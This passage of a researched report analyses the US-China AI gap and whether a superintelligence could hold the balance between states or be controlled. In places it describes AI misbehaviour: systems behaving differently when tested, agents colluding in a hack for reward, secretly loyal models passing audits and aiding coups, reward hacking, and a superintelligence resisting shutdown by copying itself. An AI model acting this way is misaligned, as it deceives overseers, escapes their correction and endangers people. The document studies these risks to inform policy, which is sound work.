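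The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. According to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, the tests DeepSeek selected made its model look about two months behind, though DeepSeek conceded a lag of three to six months in its technical paper. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because CAISI chose its tests in advance and kept some private. All these comparisons may understate the gap because they use public release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the gap because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them.

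Newer evidence suggests that the gap in hacking remained in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in AISI's earlier test, which reached step 11.

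The general gap may also be growing. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that it could reach nine months because the United States had restricted renting chips abroad that month. American companies were also making their models harder to copy.

### Ways to catch up

The easiest way to catch up is to read what the leaders publish. Researchers describe promising methods in papers and blog posts, so a follower can skip many of the experiments that failed. But the leaders benefit from published ideas too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that a new method that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold gap in computing power unchanged.

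A follower can also download an open model and adapt it, which saves the enormous cost of training one from scratch. This brings any country with competent engineers within months of the frontier. The approach works only as long as some company keeps giving its best models away, and most companies that do are Chinese.

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. CNAS (2026) notes that companies often do this legitimately, for example to make smaller versions of their own models. Distillation also lets a rival imitate skills that the leader used a lot of computing power to develop. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after it learned from 800,000 examples written by a stronger DeepSeek model. According to Anthropic, five Chinese firms collected more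 than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that American companies should be about 13 months ahead if they have 16 times as much computing power as Chinese companies. The estimate is based on how AI has improved with computing power in the past. Distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds about 3.25 months, and distillation offsets about two of them. It would therefore help Chinese companies about as much as having four times as many chips.

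This is the best available estimate, but it rests on little evidence, and some specialists think it is exaggerated. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that copied answers are useful early in training but denies that they are the main reason for Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that the known campaigns had very mixed effects. The next year should help settle the question, because Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If that lasts and Chinese models fall much further behind, distillation probably mattered a lot, although tighter limits on renting chips would make the result harder to interpret.

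Theft could close the gap much faster. A spy who copied a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would have the model with all its capabilities. But the thief would not automatically learn how to make the next version, and at the current pace the stolen model would be out of date within a year.

Followers can combine these methods and stay close behind indefinitely, but copying alone won't put them ahead. Epoch AI argues that a company with less computing power can overtake the leader only by inventing better methods faster than the leader does. DeepSeek's efficient designs show that this is possible, but a company with more chips can try more ideas.

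### Having a model without the chips to run it

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Forkast (2026). At one byte per parameter, it would take the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips just to store the model. A university could afford that many, but a government that wanted the model to do the work of a million people would need far more, and downloading the model for free would not help it get them.

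If each doubling of computing power is worth 3.25 months, a country's lag in AI quality depends on how many doublings it is behind, so a huge disadvantage in chips sets it back only a year or two. But the number of AI copies it can run falls in direct proportion to its computing power. The table applies the 3.25-month estimate to larger gaps than the one it came from, so the lags in the last two rows are rough guesses.

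| Leader's computing power compared with follower's | Follower's lag, without copying | Copies the leader can run for each of the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 6.5 months | 4 |
| 16 times | 13 months | 16 |
| 100 times | 22 months | 100 |
| 1,000 times | 32 months | 1,000 |

Open models shrink the second column to a few months for everyone but leave the third column unchanged.

One long attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Even a poor government could pay for a thousand attempts. A million AI workers, each using as much computing power every day as one attempt, would cost about $17 billion a year at GLM-5.2's price. The government might not be able to get enough chips at any price, since even Amazon says it will not have enough computing power to meet its customers' demand this year or next.

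### What middle powers could do

Some smaller countries control things that the great powers need, and this can let them hold back a great power for years. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and South Korean companies make most of the world's fast memory for AI chips. Since 2019 the Dutch and American governments have stopped ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China, which still cannot make the best chips.

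The Netherlands would find it harder to use ASML against the United States. The company builds the light sources for its most advanced machines in California, so Washington could retaliate. A sales ban would also take a long time to have much effect, because chipmakers' existing machines would keep working at least until they needed parts. Supply chokepoints are therefore more useful for negotiating access to AI than for winning a sudden crisis.

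Hosting data centres gives a country jobs, tax revenue and some physical control over chips, but the supplier may still decide who uses them. Chinese companies rent American chips in Malaysia, Singapore and Norway. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. When Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. Tom's Hardware reported that data centres in the region had spare capacity after November's new American rules on renting chips. A host could seize the chips on its territory, but it would probably not get any more.

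Middle powers could achieve more together. Europe has the lithography machines, South Korea the memory, the Gulf states money and energy, and India many engineers. If five countries that each had a hundredth of the leader's computing power pooled it, they would have a twentieth, and by the same estimate their lag without copying would fall from 22 months to 14. Open models already bring them closer than that, so a joint project would add little capability while those models remained available. Its main benefits would be a guaranteed supply of AI and the ability to run more copies of it.

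Such projects can work, but slowly. France and West Germany founded Airbus in 1970, and it did not deliver more airliners than Boeing in a year until 2003. On the ordinary-technology view, 30 years might be soon enough. But Segal warns that middle powers will never catch up if AI keeps needing huge amounts of energy, money and computing power and also starts to improve itself.

### Relying on a patron

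Britain and France faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. Britain builds its own warheads and submarines but leases its missiles from the United States. France makes everything itself, which costs more but means no ally can withhold a vital part.

A country that relies on American AI gets the best models and avoids the cost of training its own. But Segal points out that technology companies could cut off weaker states during a dispute, for instance over taxes. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model, and a government can run it on its own computers without sending data abroad. Such a model would be perhaps four to eight months behind the best ones, and the country would have to check it for hidden flaws and provide its own safeguards.

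Most middle powers would probably do best to rent leading models for ordinary work and keep an open model, with enough chips to run it, for the services they cannot do without. This would cost far less than trying to match the United States and would protect them from blackmail, though not from a patron with a decisive strategic advantage, who would no longer need their cooperation or their chipmaking machines. If they expect that, they have reason to bargain for guarantees now, while other countries still depend on what they supply.

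### When AI helps the weaker side

AI helps a weaker state most when one good copy of a model is enough. In a test by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 completed an entire simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. A small country that needed only one way into a power company's network could keep trying. The stronger country may also have more networks to defend. However, the test network had no active defenders, and the stronger country gets better models first. It can use the months before open models catch up to find and repair its own weaknesses, if its power companies and hospitals act that quickly.

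Cheap autonomous weapons could also favour a defender fighting close to home. Hasik points out that American forces overseas depend on ports, large airbases, aircraft carriers and huge stocks of supplies, all of which are good targets. If accurate autonomous weapons became widely available, he writes, China might be the one to offset the United States. A smaller country could use them against an invader too, especially if it was short of soldiers. In a long war, though, the side with more factories would still have the advantage.

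A weaker state might also make up for a worse model by using it sooner. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that how quickly armed forces adopt AI may matter more than who has the best model, and that the American military can take over a year to certify one. A rival whose models were seven months behind but entered service in three months would then be using slightly more advanced AI than the United States. The American process is not always so slow, since the military was already using Anthropic's Claude in operations against Iran in early 2026.

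The stronger state gains most where results depend on how many copies of an AI it can run and what those copies can control. Scientific research, weapons design and running an economy can all use millions of copies, and weapons and the economy also need factories. AI multiplies the advantages a rich country already has in these areas. If AI research began to speed itself up, a lag of a few months could become a very large difference in ability, and the weaker state might lose its chances in hacking as well. At the current pace, AI can probably help a small country make itself harder to attack, but it won't give that country the economy or the army of a great power.

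## Could a superintelligence hold the balance between states itself?

A country too weak to restrain a great power may need a third party to do it. Political scientists call a state that does this the holder of the balance. It avoids permanent alliances and supports whichever side is weaker, so neither can dominate. A superintelligence that belonged to no state, or to many, might be able to do the same.

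### What Britain did in Europe

Britain is the standard example of a state that held the balance. In the War of the Spanish Succession, which began in 1701, it fought to keep France and Spain from coming under one ruler, and backed an Austrian archduke for the Spanish throne. After the archduke inherited Austria in 1711, gaining Spain as well would have made Austria too strong, so Britain abandoned him and made peace with France. In January 1815, nine months after helping to defeat Napoleon, Britain signed a secret treaty with France and Austria against its recent allies Russia and Prussia.

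Four conditions let Britain hold the balance of power in Europe. It was strong enough to tip the scale, because it had the best navy and could pay for other countries' armies. It was independent, because no continental state could easily invade it. It was ready to change sides. And it limited its aims in Europe, where it wanted trade and security more than territory, so other states had little reason to unite against it. Historians disagree about how deliberate the policy was. Britain also conquered a large empire elsewhere, so its restraint depended on where it thought its interests lay. By 1914 it was so closely aligned with France and Russia that it could hardly have changed sides.

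The strength of the holder has an upper limit as well as a lower one. If two rivals have strengths A and B, with A the larger, a third party of strength H can hold the balance only if

A − B < H < A + B

The third party cannot rescue the weaker side if its strength is below the lower limit, and it can rule both rivals if its strength is above the upper limit, because they cannot overrule it even together. If A is 50 and B is 40, H has to be between 10 and 90, a ninefold range that takes a little over three doublings to cross. A machine would cross it in about three years if its strength doubled every year, or about three months if it doubled every month.

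The example reduces strength to a single number and ignores the rivals' own growth. Its upper limit also assumes that the rivals would unite. A clever third party could prevent this by offering one of them a better deal, so it might dominate both well before H reached 90. Still, the example shows why the pace of AI matters, since slower development would give states longer to notice that a balancer was becoming a ruler. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan by Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and others to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

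A superintelligence could take on this role in four main ways.

| Arrangement | Strength | Independence | Changing sides | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector or arbiter | Only what states lend it | Good, if both sides can check it | Can rule against either side | Good, since it has no forces |
| System that several states run together | Potentially great | Depends on who hosts it | Members may block it | Depends on its members |
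| AI that acts for itself | Potentially great | Complete | Possible | Unknown |
| Several AIs that check one another | Limited by the others | Poor, if states own them | Possible | Lasts while they stay rivals |

### An inspector that both sides trust

Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could help monitor arms-control agreements and might be less prone than people to the emotions and misperceptions that lead to war. It could also solve the old problem that human inspectors remember the secrets they see. Two governments could put an AI inspector in a sealed computer, show it secret data, let it report only whether each side was complying, and then erase it.

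Between 1996 and 2002, American, Russian and international arms-control specialists developed prototypes of a much simpler version, which measured the plutonium in a closed container and showed only a green or a red light. No treaty ever used the equipment. An AI inspector could answer many more questions, but it would be much harder to trust. Engineers from both countries can take a radiation detector apart and check every component, but nobody can yet interpret a large neural network well enough to rule out a hidden loyalty. Tests provide only limited reassurance because, as Rendall and colleagues note, leading AI systems can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them.

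An AI could also settle disputes. Great powers sometimes accept arbitration. In 1872 a tribunal ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million for damage done by Confederate warships built in British shipyards, and Britain paid. But China rejected a tribunal's ruling on the South China Sea in 2016, and nobody could make it comply. An AI arbiter might give wiser judgments, but it would have the same difficulty enforcing them against a great power that thought its vital interests were at stake.

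An inspector or arbiter can therefore influence the balance only through the states that act on its findings. If it reported a secret data centre early enough, the other states could respond.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States has once before offered to put a decisive technology under joint control. In 1946, when it alone had the atomic bomb, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) reports that the authority would have owned all the world's uranium and thorium mines, overseen nuclear research and production, inspected for secret weapons programmes and licensed peaceful uses. The committee also wanted to spread the authority's plants among many countries, so that if one state seized the plants on its territory, its rivals could seize those on theirs and prevent a monopoly.

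President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. He added sanctions for violators and insisted that no member of the UN Security Council could veto them. The United States would begin to destroy its bombs only once the system was working. A few days later the Soviet Union replied with the Gromyko Plan, under which states would disarm first and set up controls afterwards.

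Each government asked the other to accept the more dangerous part of the transition. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors while the United States still had atomic bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. The talks ended in stalemate, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

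States that tried to share control of a superintelligence would face the veto problem again. Suppose five great powers each hold a key, and the system acts only when enough of them agree. If it needs all five keys, each power can block any action against itself. If it needs four, any four powers can use it against the fifth. No voting rule avoids this, because if a jointly run system can restrain each of its owners, the other owners can use it as a weapon. A state that expects to be outvoted will refuse to join.

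The plan failed for reasons beyond its design. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure overdetermined, since the United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world and had been losing trust in each other since early 1945. By mid-1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had for the plan, and the Soviet Union was secretly working on a bomb with the help of information its spies had stolen from Los Alamos. ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, concludes in *Cold War to Code War* that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity. This partly explains the failure, but Soviet leaders also had good reason to expect that a majority without a veto would side with the United States.

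More hopefully, Zaidi and Dafoe find that radical proposals can become official policy when people are frightened enough, and that influential Americans seriously considered giving up the US nuclear monopoly. But those Americans had just seen atomic bombs destroy two cities, whereas governments might have to agree on superintelligence before it has done comparable harm.

### Proposals for a joint AI project

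Several recent proposals resemble the plans of 1946, though they differ in how much they ask states to give up. In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested an international authority that would inspect and audit the most powerful AI projects but leave companies and countries to run them. Rendall and colleagues describe more ambitious plans that would concentrate advanced AI research in one international monopoly. Rendall and colleagues count Miles Brundage's "CERN for AI" among these plans, along with proposals by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by the philosopher William MacAskill.

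CERN, the European physics laboratory, is an attractive model for a joint AI project because it has worked for 70 years. However, its members were free to build particle accelerators of their own, and none of them feared that another would conquer the world with its results. Intelsat, which a group of countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, is closer to what the United States might accept, since Washington started with about 61 percent of the votes. The Soviet Union stayed out and helped to found a rival organisation. A joint AI project on Intelsat's terms might unite America's allies, but it would be one side in the balance of power, with China on the other.

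Zaidi and Dafoe list several reasons why joint control would be harder for AI than for nuclear energy. Private companies do most AI development, whereas governments controlled the early nuclear programmes. AI is already a major part of the economy, so strict controls would cost more. It is also harder to verify what other countries are doing. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a country has a secure second strike, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI would stop being useful, so even a state that felt safe would have reason to cheat.

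The 1946 plan also relied on uranium being scarce. By the 1950s prospectors had found much more of it, and controlling the mines was no longer practical. Advanced chips are scarce today, but Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. A joint monopoly based on chips might therefore be temporary.

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. Nuclear history supports this. In 1957 governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear materials but does not own them, and it still exists.

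Inspection alone might not be enough for superintelligence. The Acheson-Lilienthal committee argued that an authority has to be at the forefront of a technology to recognise threats from it. By the same reasoning, an AI authority would need AI at least as good as anything it inspected. But if the authority built the world's best system to supervise all the others, states would have to worry about who supervised the authority.

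### An AI that acts for itself

An AI that answered to no government would avoid the quarrels over votes and over which state hosts it, and it could support whichever state was weaker. But it would need its own computing power, electricity and defences, and nobody could dismiss it if it supported the wrong side. Britain was restrained partly because its army was small and other states could have united against it. An AI that could defeat all states combined would be restrained only by its own goals, so its restraint would depend on whether people can give it the right ones.

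A superintelligence could also play states against one another for its own benefit. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor, who imagined an AI that sent copies of its code to governments with little to lose and promised to help them achieve world domination. This would look like holding the balance, because the AI would strengthen weak states against strong ones.

*Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* argues that even a greedy superintelligence might not take everything. A ruler who takes a share of all production gains when people produce more. Suppose people produce 100 units when the ruler takes nothing, and one unit less for each percentage point the ruler takes. A ruler who took 90 percent would get 9 units, while one who took half would get 25. In this model, the superintelligence would be a "rational autocrat" rather than a destroyer. That would be better than extinction,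 but a balancer would need far more restraint. The argument also holds only while human production is worth having, which it might not be in the fully automated economy that Binder describes.

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers a world where people and AI could seriously harm each other, and applies the bargaining theory that political scientists use for wars between states. Fighting harms both sides, so there should be a deal that both prefer. For example, the two sides might be dividing resources worth 100, with the AI having a 60 percent chance of winning them all in a war and each side losing 10 from the fighting. The AI could then expect 50 from war and humanity could expect 30, so both would do better with any division that gives the AI between 50 and 70.

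Goldstein thinks humanity and the AI might still fight, partly because each side may misjudge the other. AI capabilities are hard to measure, people cannot read an AI's reasoning reliably, and the two sides may interpret the same facts differently. They also face the commitment problem that can cause preventive attacks. If the AI's chance of winning will rise to 95 percent next year, it will then expect 85 out of 100 from fighting, so a peaceful deal would leave humanity at most 15. Humanity could expect 30 from fighting now, so it might attack unless the AI could commit in advance not to use its later advantage. States settle many disputes at natural stopping points such as rivers and old borders, but there may be none that people and AI both recognise.

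His remedies include better measurement, limits on how quickly AI improves, designing AI to be more like people, and letting it take part in democratic institutions. He concentrates on AI of roughly human ability, and his analysis applies best to that case. Bargaining requires each side to be able to hurt the other. A superintelligence that was certain to win with few losses would have little reason to bargain, so people would have to reach any agreement before it became that strong.

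### Several AIs that check one another

If one superintelligence is too dangerous, several might restrain each other. In the same economic model, competition limits how much each AI takes, because people can leave for a rival that takes less. This result assumes that people can move and that rivals will accept them. A country cannot move away from a hostile AI, though it might buy protection from another one.

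In the most likely version of this arrangement, the United States and China each have a superintelligence. Neither system would be independent, so this would just be the existing balance of power with better weapons. It could be stable if the two systems were about equally capable, but it would break down if one improved much faster than the other.

AIs that belonged to no state would be more independent, but they could cooperate with each other against people. In August 2026, METR published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved and collaborated in the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get rewards. The agents all came from one company, so the incident is weaker evidence about systems that different developers build for different purposes.

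### A balance or a hierarchy?

International relations theorists use "anarchy" to mean the lack of any authority above states. A superintelligence that could restrain every great power at once would be such an authority, so it would replace anarchy with hierarchy. This would not be a balance of power, though people might welcome it as they welcome a police force at home.

*Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* (Tinnirello, 2019) applies to superintelligence the theory that states seek as much power as possible because they can never be sure of each other's intentions. Rendall and colleagues cite Tinnirello when they argue that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could turn anarchy into hierarchy. They add that if the system escaped control, it might "itself become the hierarch". Tinnirello also discusses Bostrom's principle that superintelligence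 should benefit all humanity. If offensive realism is right, a government that could build a weapon would be unlikely to build a neutral balancer instead.

In *Bounding Superpowers* (2024), Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh write that a superintelligence would have powers people have traditionally attributed to gods. They look for an answer in republican constitutionalism, the tradition of limiting power by dividing it and putting it under law. In his earlier book *Bounding Power*, Deudney argued that people need protection from hierarchy as well as from anarchy. One of his main examples was the early United States, where the central government could settle disputes between the states but had only a small army, and the states had their own militias.

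In the earlier formula, such a constitution keeps H below A + B. States could give a shared AI limited computing power and a narrow set of duties, and keep enough force to shut it down. Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* makes a similar case for dividing power over AI, citing the Greek historian Polybius. He thought the Roman Republic was stable because its consuls, senate and assemblies could each block the others. But little more than a century after he wrote, generals with loyal armies destroyed that system. Constitutions work best when the parts are comparable in strength. If one part can outthink all the others and is still improving, the limits on it may stop working within a year.

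States could also try to build the limits into the AI itself. The foreclosure guarantees that Patell and Guest propose for an American AI might also suit a shared one, if its rules prevented it from helping anyone overthrow a government. But a system that could never threaten a government's survival would have trouble stopping a great power determined to go to war.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people need not create a single powerful agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that many specialised AI services could together do everything people want from a superintelligence. One might design medicines, another write software and a third check that software. Each would have a limited task, and people could compare the answers of systems with different designs and training, which would make it hard for the systems to collude in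 deceiving anyone.

This is the best reply to the fear that a machine would become the ruler, but it doesn't remove the danger from people. A government that controlled thousands of excellent services could combine them for weapons, surveillance and planning, and might gain as much power over others as a ruling machine would. Competition would also push governments and companies to connect the services and let them act with less supervision. And if Drexler's approach succeeded, states would still hold the balance themselves, with better tools, because there would be no independent machine to hold it for them.

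### What the ordinary-technology view leaves of the idea

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect something close to this outcome, because they think a highly intelligent system has little power unless people give it money, machines and permission to act. On their view, AI could be useful for verification but could not be an actor in its own right.

Summerscales describes how Soviet leaders resisted Western inspectors for decades, and how satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling eventually made it possible to watch nuclear activities from a distance. AI could do similar monitoring on a larger scale, comparing satellite images with electricity use, chip shipments and construction records to find undeclared data centres. The superpowers also sometimes helped each other directly. Rendall and colleagues mention that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action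 links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

Monitoring works less well when military and civilian AI are almost the same. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe call this an arms-control "dead zone". They propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military systems recognisable, for example by giving them distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Governments could encourage companies to join by paying more for approved systems and shutting others out of their markets. Such a cartel is more realistic than a world authority, though it would do little about a civilian system powerful enough to upset the balance.

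An AI inspector could help verify the agreement Bessent announced in November 2026 to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. It could read the software of an American or Chinese weapon and confirm that an officer has to approve each attack. But the owner could install different software an hour later, so the two governments would also need a way to know that the weapon was still running the version the inspector read.

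## Who would control a superintelligence?

An agreement between governments to keep humans in charge of AI is useful only if those governments control the AI in their own countries. In the United States, private companies build the most capable models, store them and decide who may use them, so if the country won the AI race, a company rather than the government might control the superintelligence. A few people inside a company or a government might also take control, or the superintelligence might pursue goals that nobody chose.

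### What a government can command

Governments make the laws and control most of the weapons. In 1946 Congress gave the US government ownership of the country's fissile material and the plants that produced it, and Congress could pass a similar law for superintelligence. A president acting alone has less power. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so.

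Practical control is harder to acquire. To use a model, a government needs a copy of its weights, enough chips to run it and people who know how it works. To stay ahead, it also needs people who can build the next model. American companies have most of these things. Segal reports that private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. He adds that the leading companies understand their technology better than regulators do, so a sudden advance could catch the government unprepared.

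In late 2025 and early 2026, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. It designated the company a supply chain risk, apparently to punish it and intimidate others, while American forces were still using Anthropic's Claude in operations against Iran. The Pentagon could damage Anthropic's business, but its power was limited because it depended on the company's product.

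The Chinese government has more control over its companies. Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party is in charge, although its interests and the companies' sometimes differ. In November 2020, for example, regulators halted a sale of about $34 billion of shares in the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised the regulators shortly before.

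The American government has so far left most decisions to the companies. In the accord of September 2026, each company promised to monitor its own models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. The accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), leaves open whether the steps should later become law.

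Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, contrasts this with an order Trump issued in June, which set up a voluntary system for the government to examine leading models before release. Even that system would reveal little about a model a company kept for its own use. The administration deliberately chose to rely on cooperation. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

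### What a company can command

Companies can stop their own systems much faster than a legislature can pass a law. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training and other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

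These decisions are evidence that companies will sometimes give up money and time for safety. They also show how much depends on a company's own judgement, because the company that pauses also decides when to resume. Withholding a dangerous model can protect the public, but the company's own staff may still be able to use it, which would give a few people abilities that nobody else has.

Even inside a company, the people with legal authority may not have control. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The company would have been worth little without them, and Altman was back within five days.

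A company that wanted to defy a government would have more trouble. Its data centres are on some country's territory and need electricity, and most of its chips come from other firms. The British East India Company was in a stronger position, because it had a private army about twice the size of Britain's, which it used to conquer much of India. States can regain control of powerful companies, but in this case it took 85 years. Parliament began to regulate the company in 1773 and did not take over its territory until 1858, after a large rebellion.

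Segal warns that companies with superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power. A government could probably prevent this if it acted early, since police can shut down a data centre. But officials might not realise they needed to act until the company's AI could stop them.

### A small group inside either one

People who try to seize power have always needed others' help. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but the KGB's special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection, because a ruler could replace soldiers and officials with machines. The OpenAI employees' threat to leave, which brought Altman back, would also have been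 much weaker if AI could have done their work.

The risk of exposure is one of the main things that stop coups, and a plot that needs almost nobody mostly avoids it. Suppose each person in a plot independently has a 1 percent chance of exposing it. A plot that needs 500 people then has less than a 1 percent chance of staying secret, while one that needs 100 has a 37 percent chance and one that needs ten has a 90 percent chance. The exact numbers mean little, because real plotters choose people they trust and one defector may encourage others.

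Davidson and his co-authors identify three risk factors. First, leaders could give government or military work to AI systems loyal to them personally instead of to the law. This could happen gradually, with each replacement looking like an ordinary improvement in efficiency.

Second, insiders at an AI developer could train a model to serve them secretly while it appeared to obey its official owners. If that model helped to train later ones, it could give them the same loyalty. An army might then buy robots run by these models, which would pass every test and later take part in a coup.

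Third, a few people could have exclusive access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. They could use it to gain power step by step before they attempted anything that looked like a coup.

| Risk factor | Proposed safeguard | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI is loyal to particular leaders | Train it to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup | Leaders may be able to change the training |
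| AI has a secret loyalty | Let independent experts audit the models and how developers train them | Tests may miss a loyalty that the model hides |
| Few people can use the best AI | Give several institutions access and buy critical systems from several developers | Wider access makes theft and misuse easier |

A model's refusal to help with a coup could be a very powerful safeguard. Soldiers each decide whether to obey, but copies of the same model will usually make the same decision, so the plotters would lose all of them at once. The same uniformity would help plotters who could retrain the model to obey, so control over training may matter more than the right to give the system orders.

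On the ordinary-technology view, this danger is distant because armed forces would take decades to replace most of their people. But a coup may not require replacing most of them. Samuel Doe and 16 other soldiers seized Liberia's presidential mansion in 1980, and they kept power because most of the army went along. A small group with AI would also need the rest of the country to obey it or be unable to resist. Established democracies have many more officials, courts and armed units that could refuse to obey, so AI would have to do much more there than help a group seize one building.

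Fear of losing a race could weaken these protections. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises about how the US government should respond to AGI. Participants who thought the first country to develop it would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those procedures are slow partly because they give many people a chance to object. A president who bypassed them to beat China might find it easier to bypass them for other reasons. Aschenbrenner wants America to win partly because superintelligence could make a dictatorship last, but Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home.

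### The system itself

All these struggles for control rest on the assumption that somebody can make the system do what they want. Amadori and colleagues find that disagreement over this assumption separates people who expect the first owner of superintelligence to dominate the world from those who expect humanity to lose control of it. Both groups expect rapid progress and enormous power.

The alignment problem is the difficulty of making AI pursue the goals people intend. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, developers reward a system for results they want, but the reward only approximates what they care about. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it outscored human players without finishing the race.

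A system can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that seems correct. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in 2022 to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end, because moving right had earned the same reward during training. As Rendall and colleagues explain, training rewards what a system does without revealing why it does it. Researchers can find the mistake in a video game by moving the coin, but they might discover a superintelligence's wrong goal only after giving it real power.

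A superintelligence with the wrong goal would be dangerous even if it had no consciousness and no ill will towards people. Money and computing power would help it achieve almost any goal, so it might try to get them. Staying switched on would help too, so it might try to stop people from turning it off, perhaps by copying itself to other computers or persuading someone to leave it running. People who stood in its way might suffer incidentally, as animals do when a dam floods their habitat.

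Some philosophers hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover the right moral values by itself. Rendall and colleagues reply that this hope rests on a disputed view of morality, and that a system might understand moral truths without acting on them. The second point seems right, since people often do things they know are wrong.

Nobody knows how likely a superintelligence is to seek power against human wishes. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 percent thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043, though such an AI might be too weak to do much harm. Hadshar reviewed the evidence that year and thought it hard to be extremely confident either that the danger was large or that there was none.

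People could also lose control by giving it away. Amadori and colleagues describe a path on which AI gradually replaces people throughout the economy, politics and society, until people have too little influence to take back control. This would not require any machine to rebel, because companies and governments would hand over one task after another as AI came to do each one better or more cheaply.

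### Why a race makes alignment harder

Developers can build a powerful system faster if they don't have to make it safe. Rendall and colleagues therefore expect a race between the United States and China to leave less time for alignment research and draw people and money away from it. Secrecy would also make it harder for researchers in the two countries to work together and for the public to debate the risks. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks and colleagues that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind a rival.

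The least careful developer may also determine the outcome. Suppose five projects can each build a superintelligence, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that an unsafe system is safe. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 41 percent. The actual risk might be lower if the projects learned from one another, or higher if they were all rushing.

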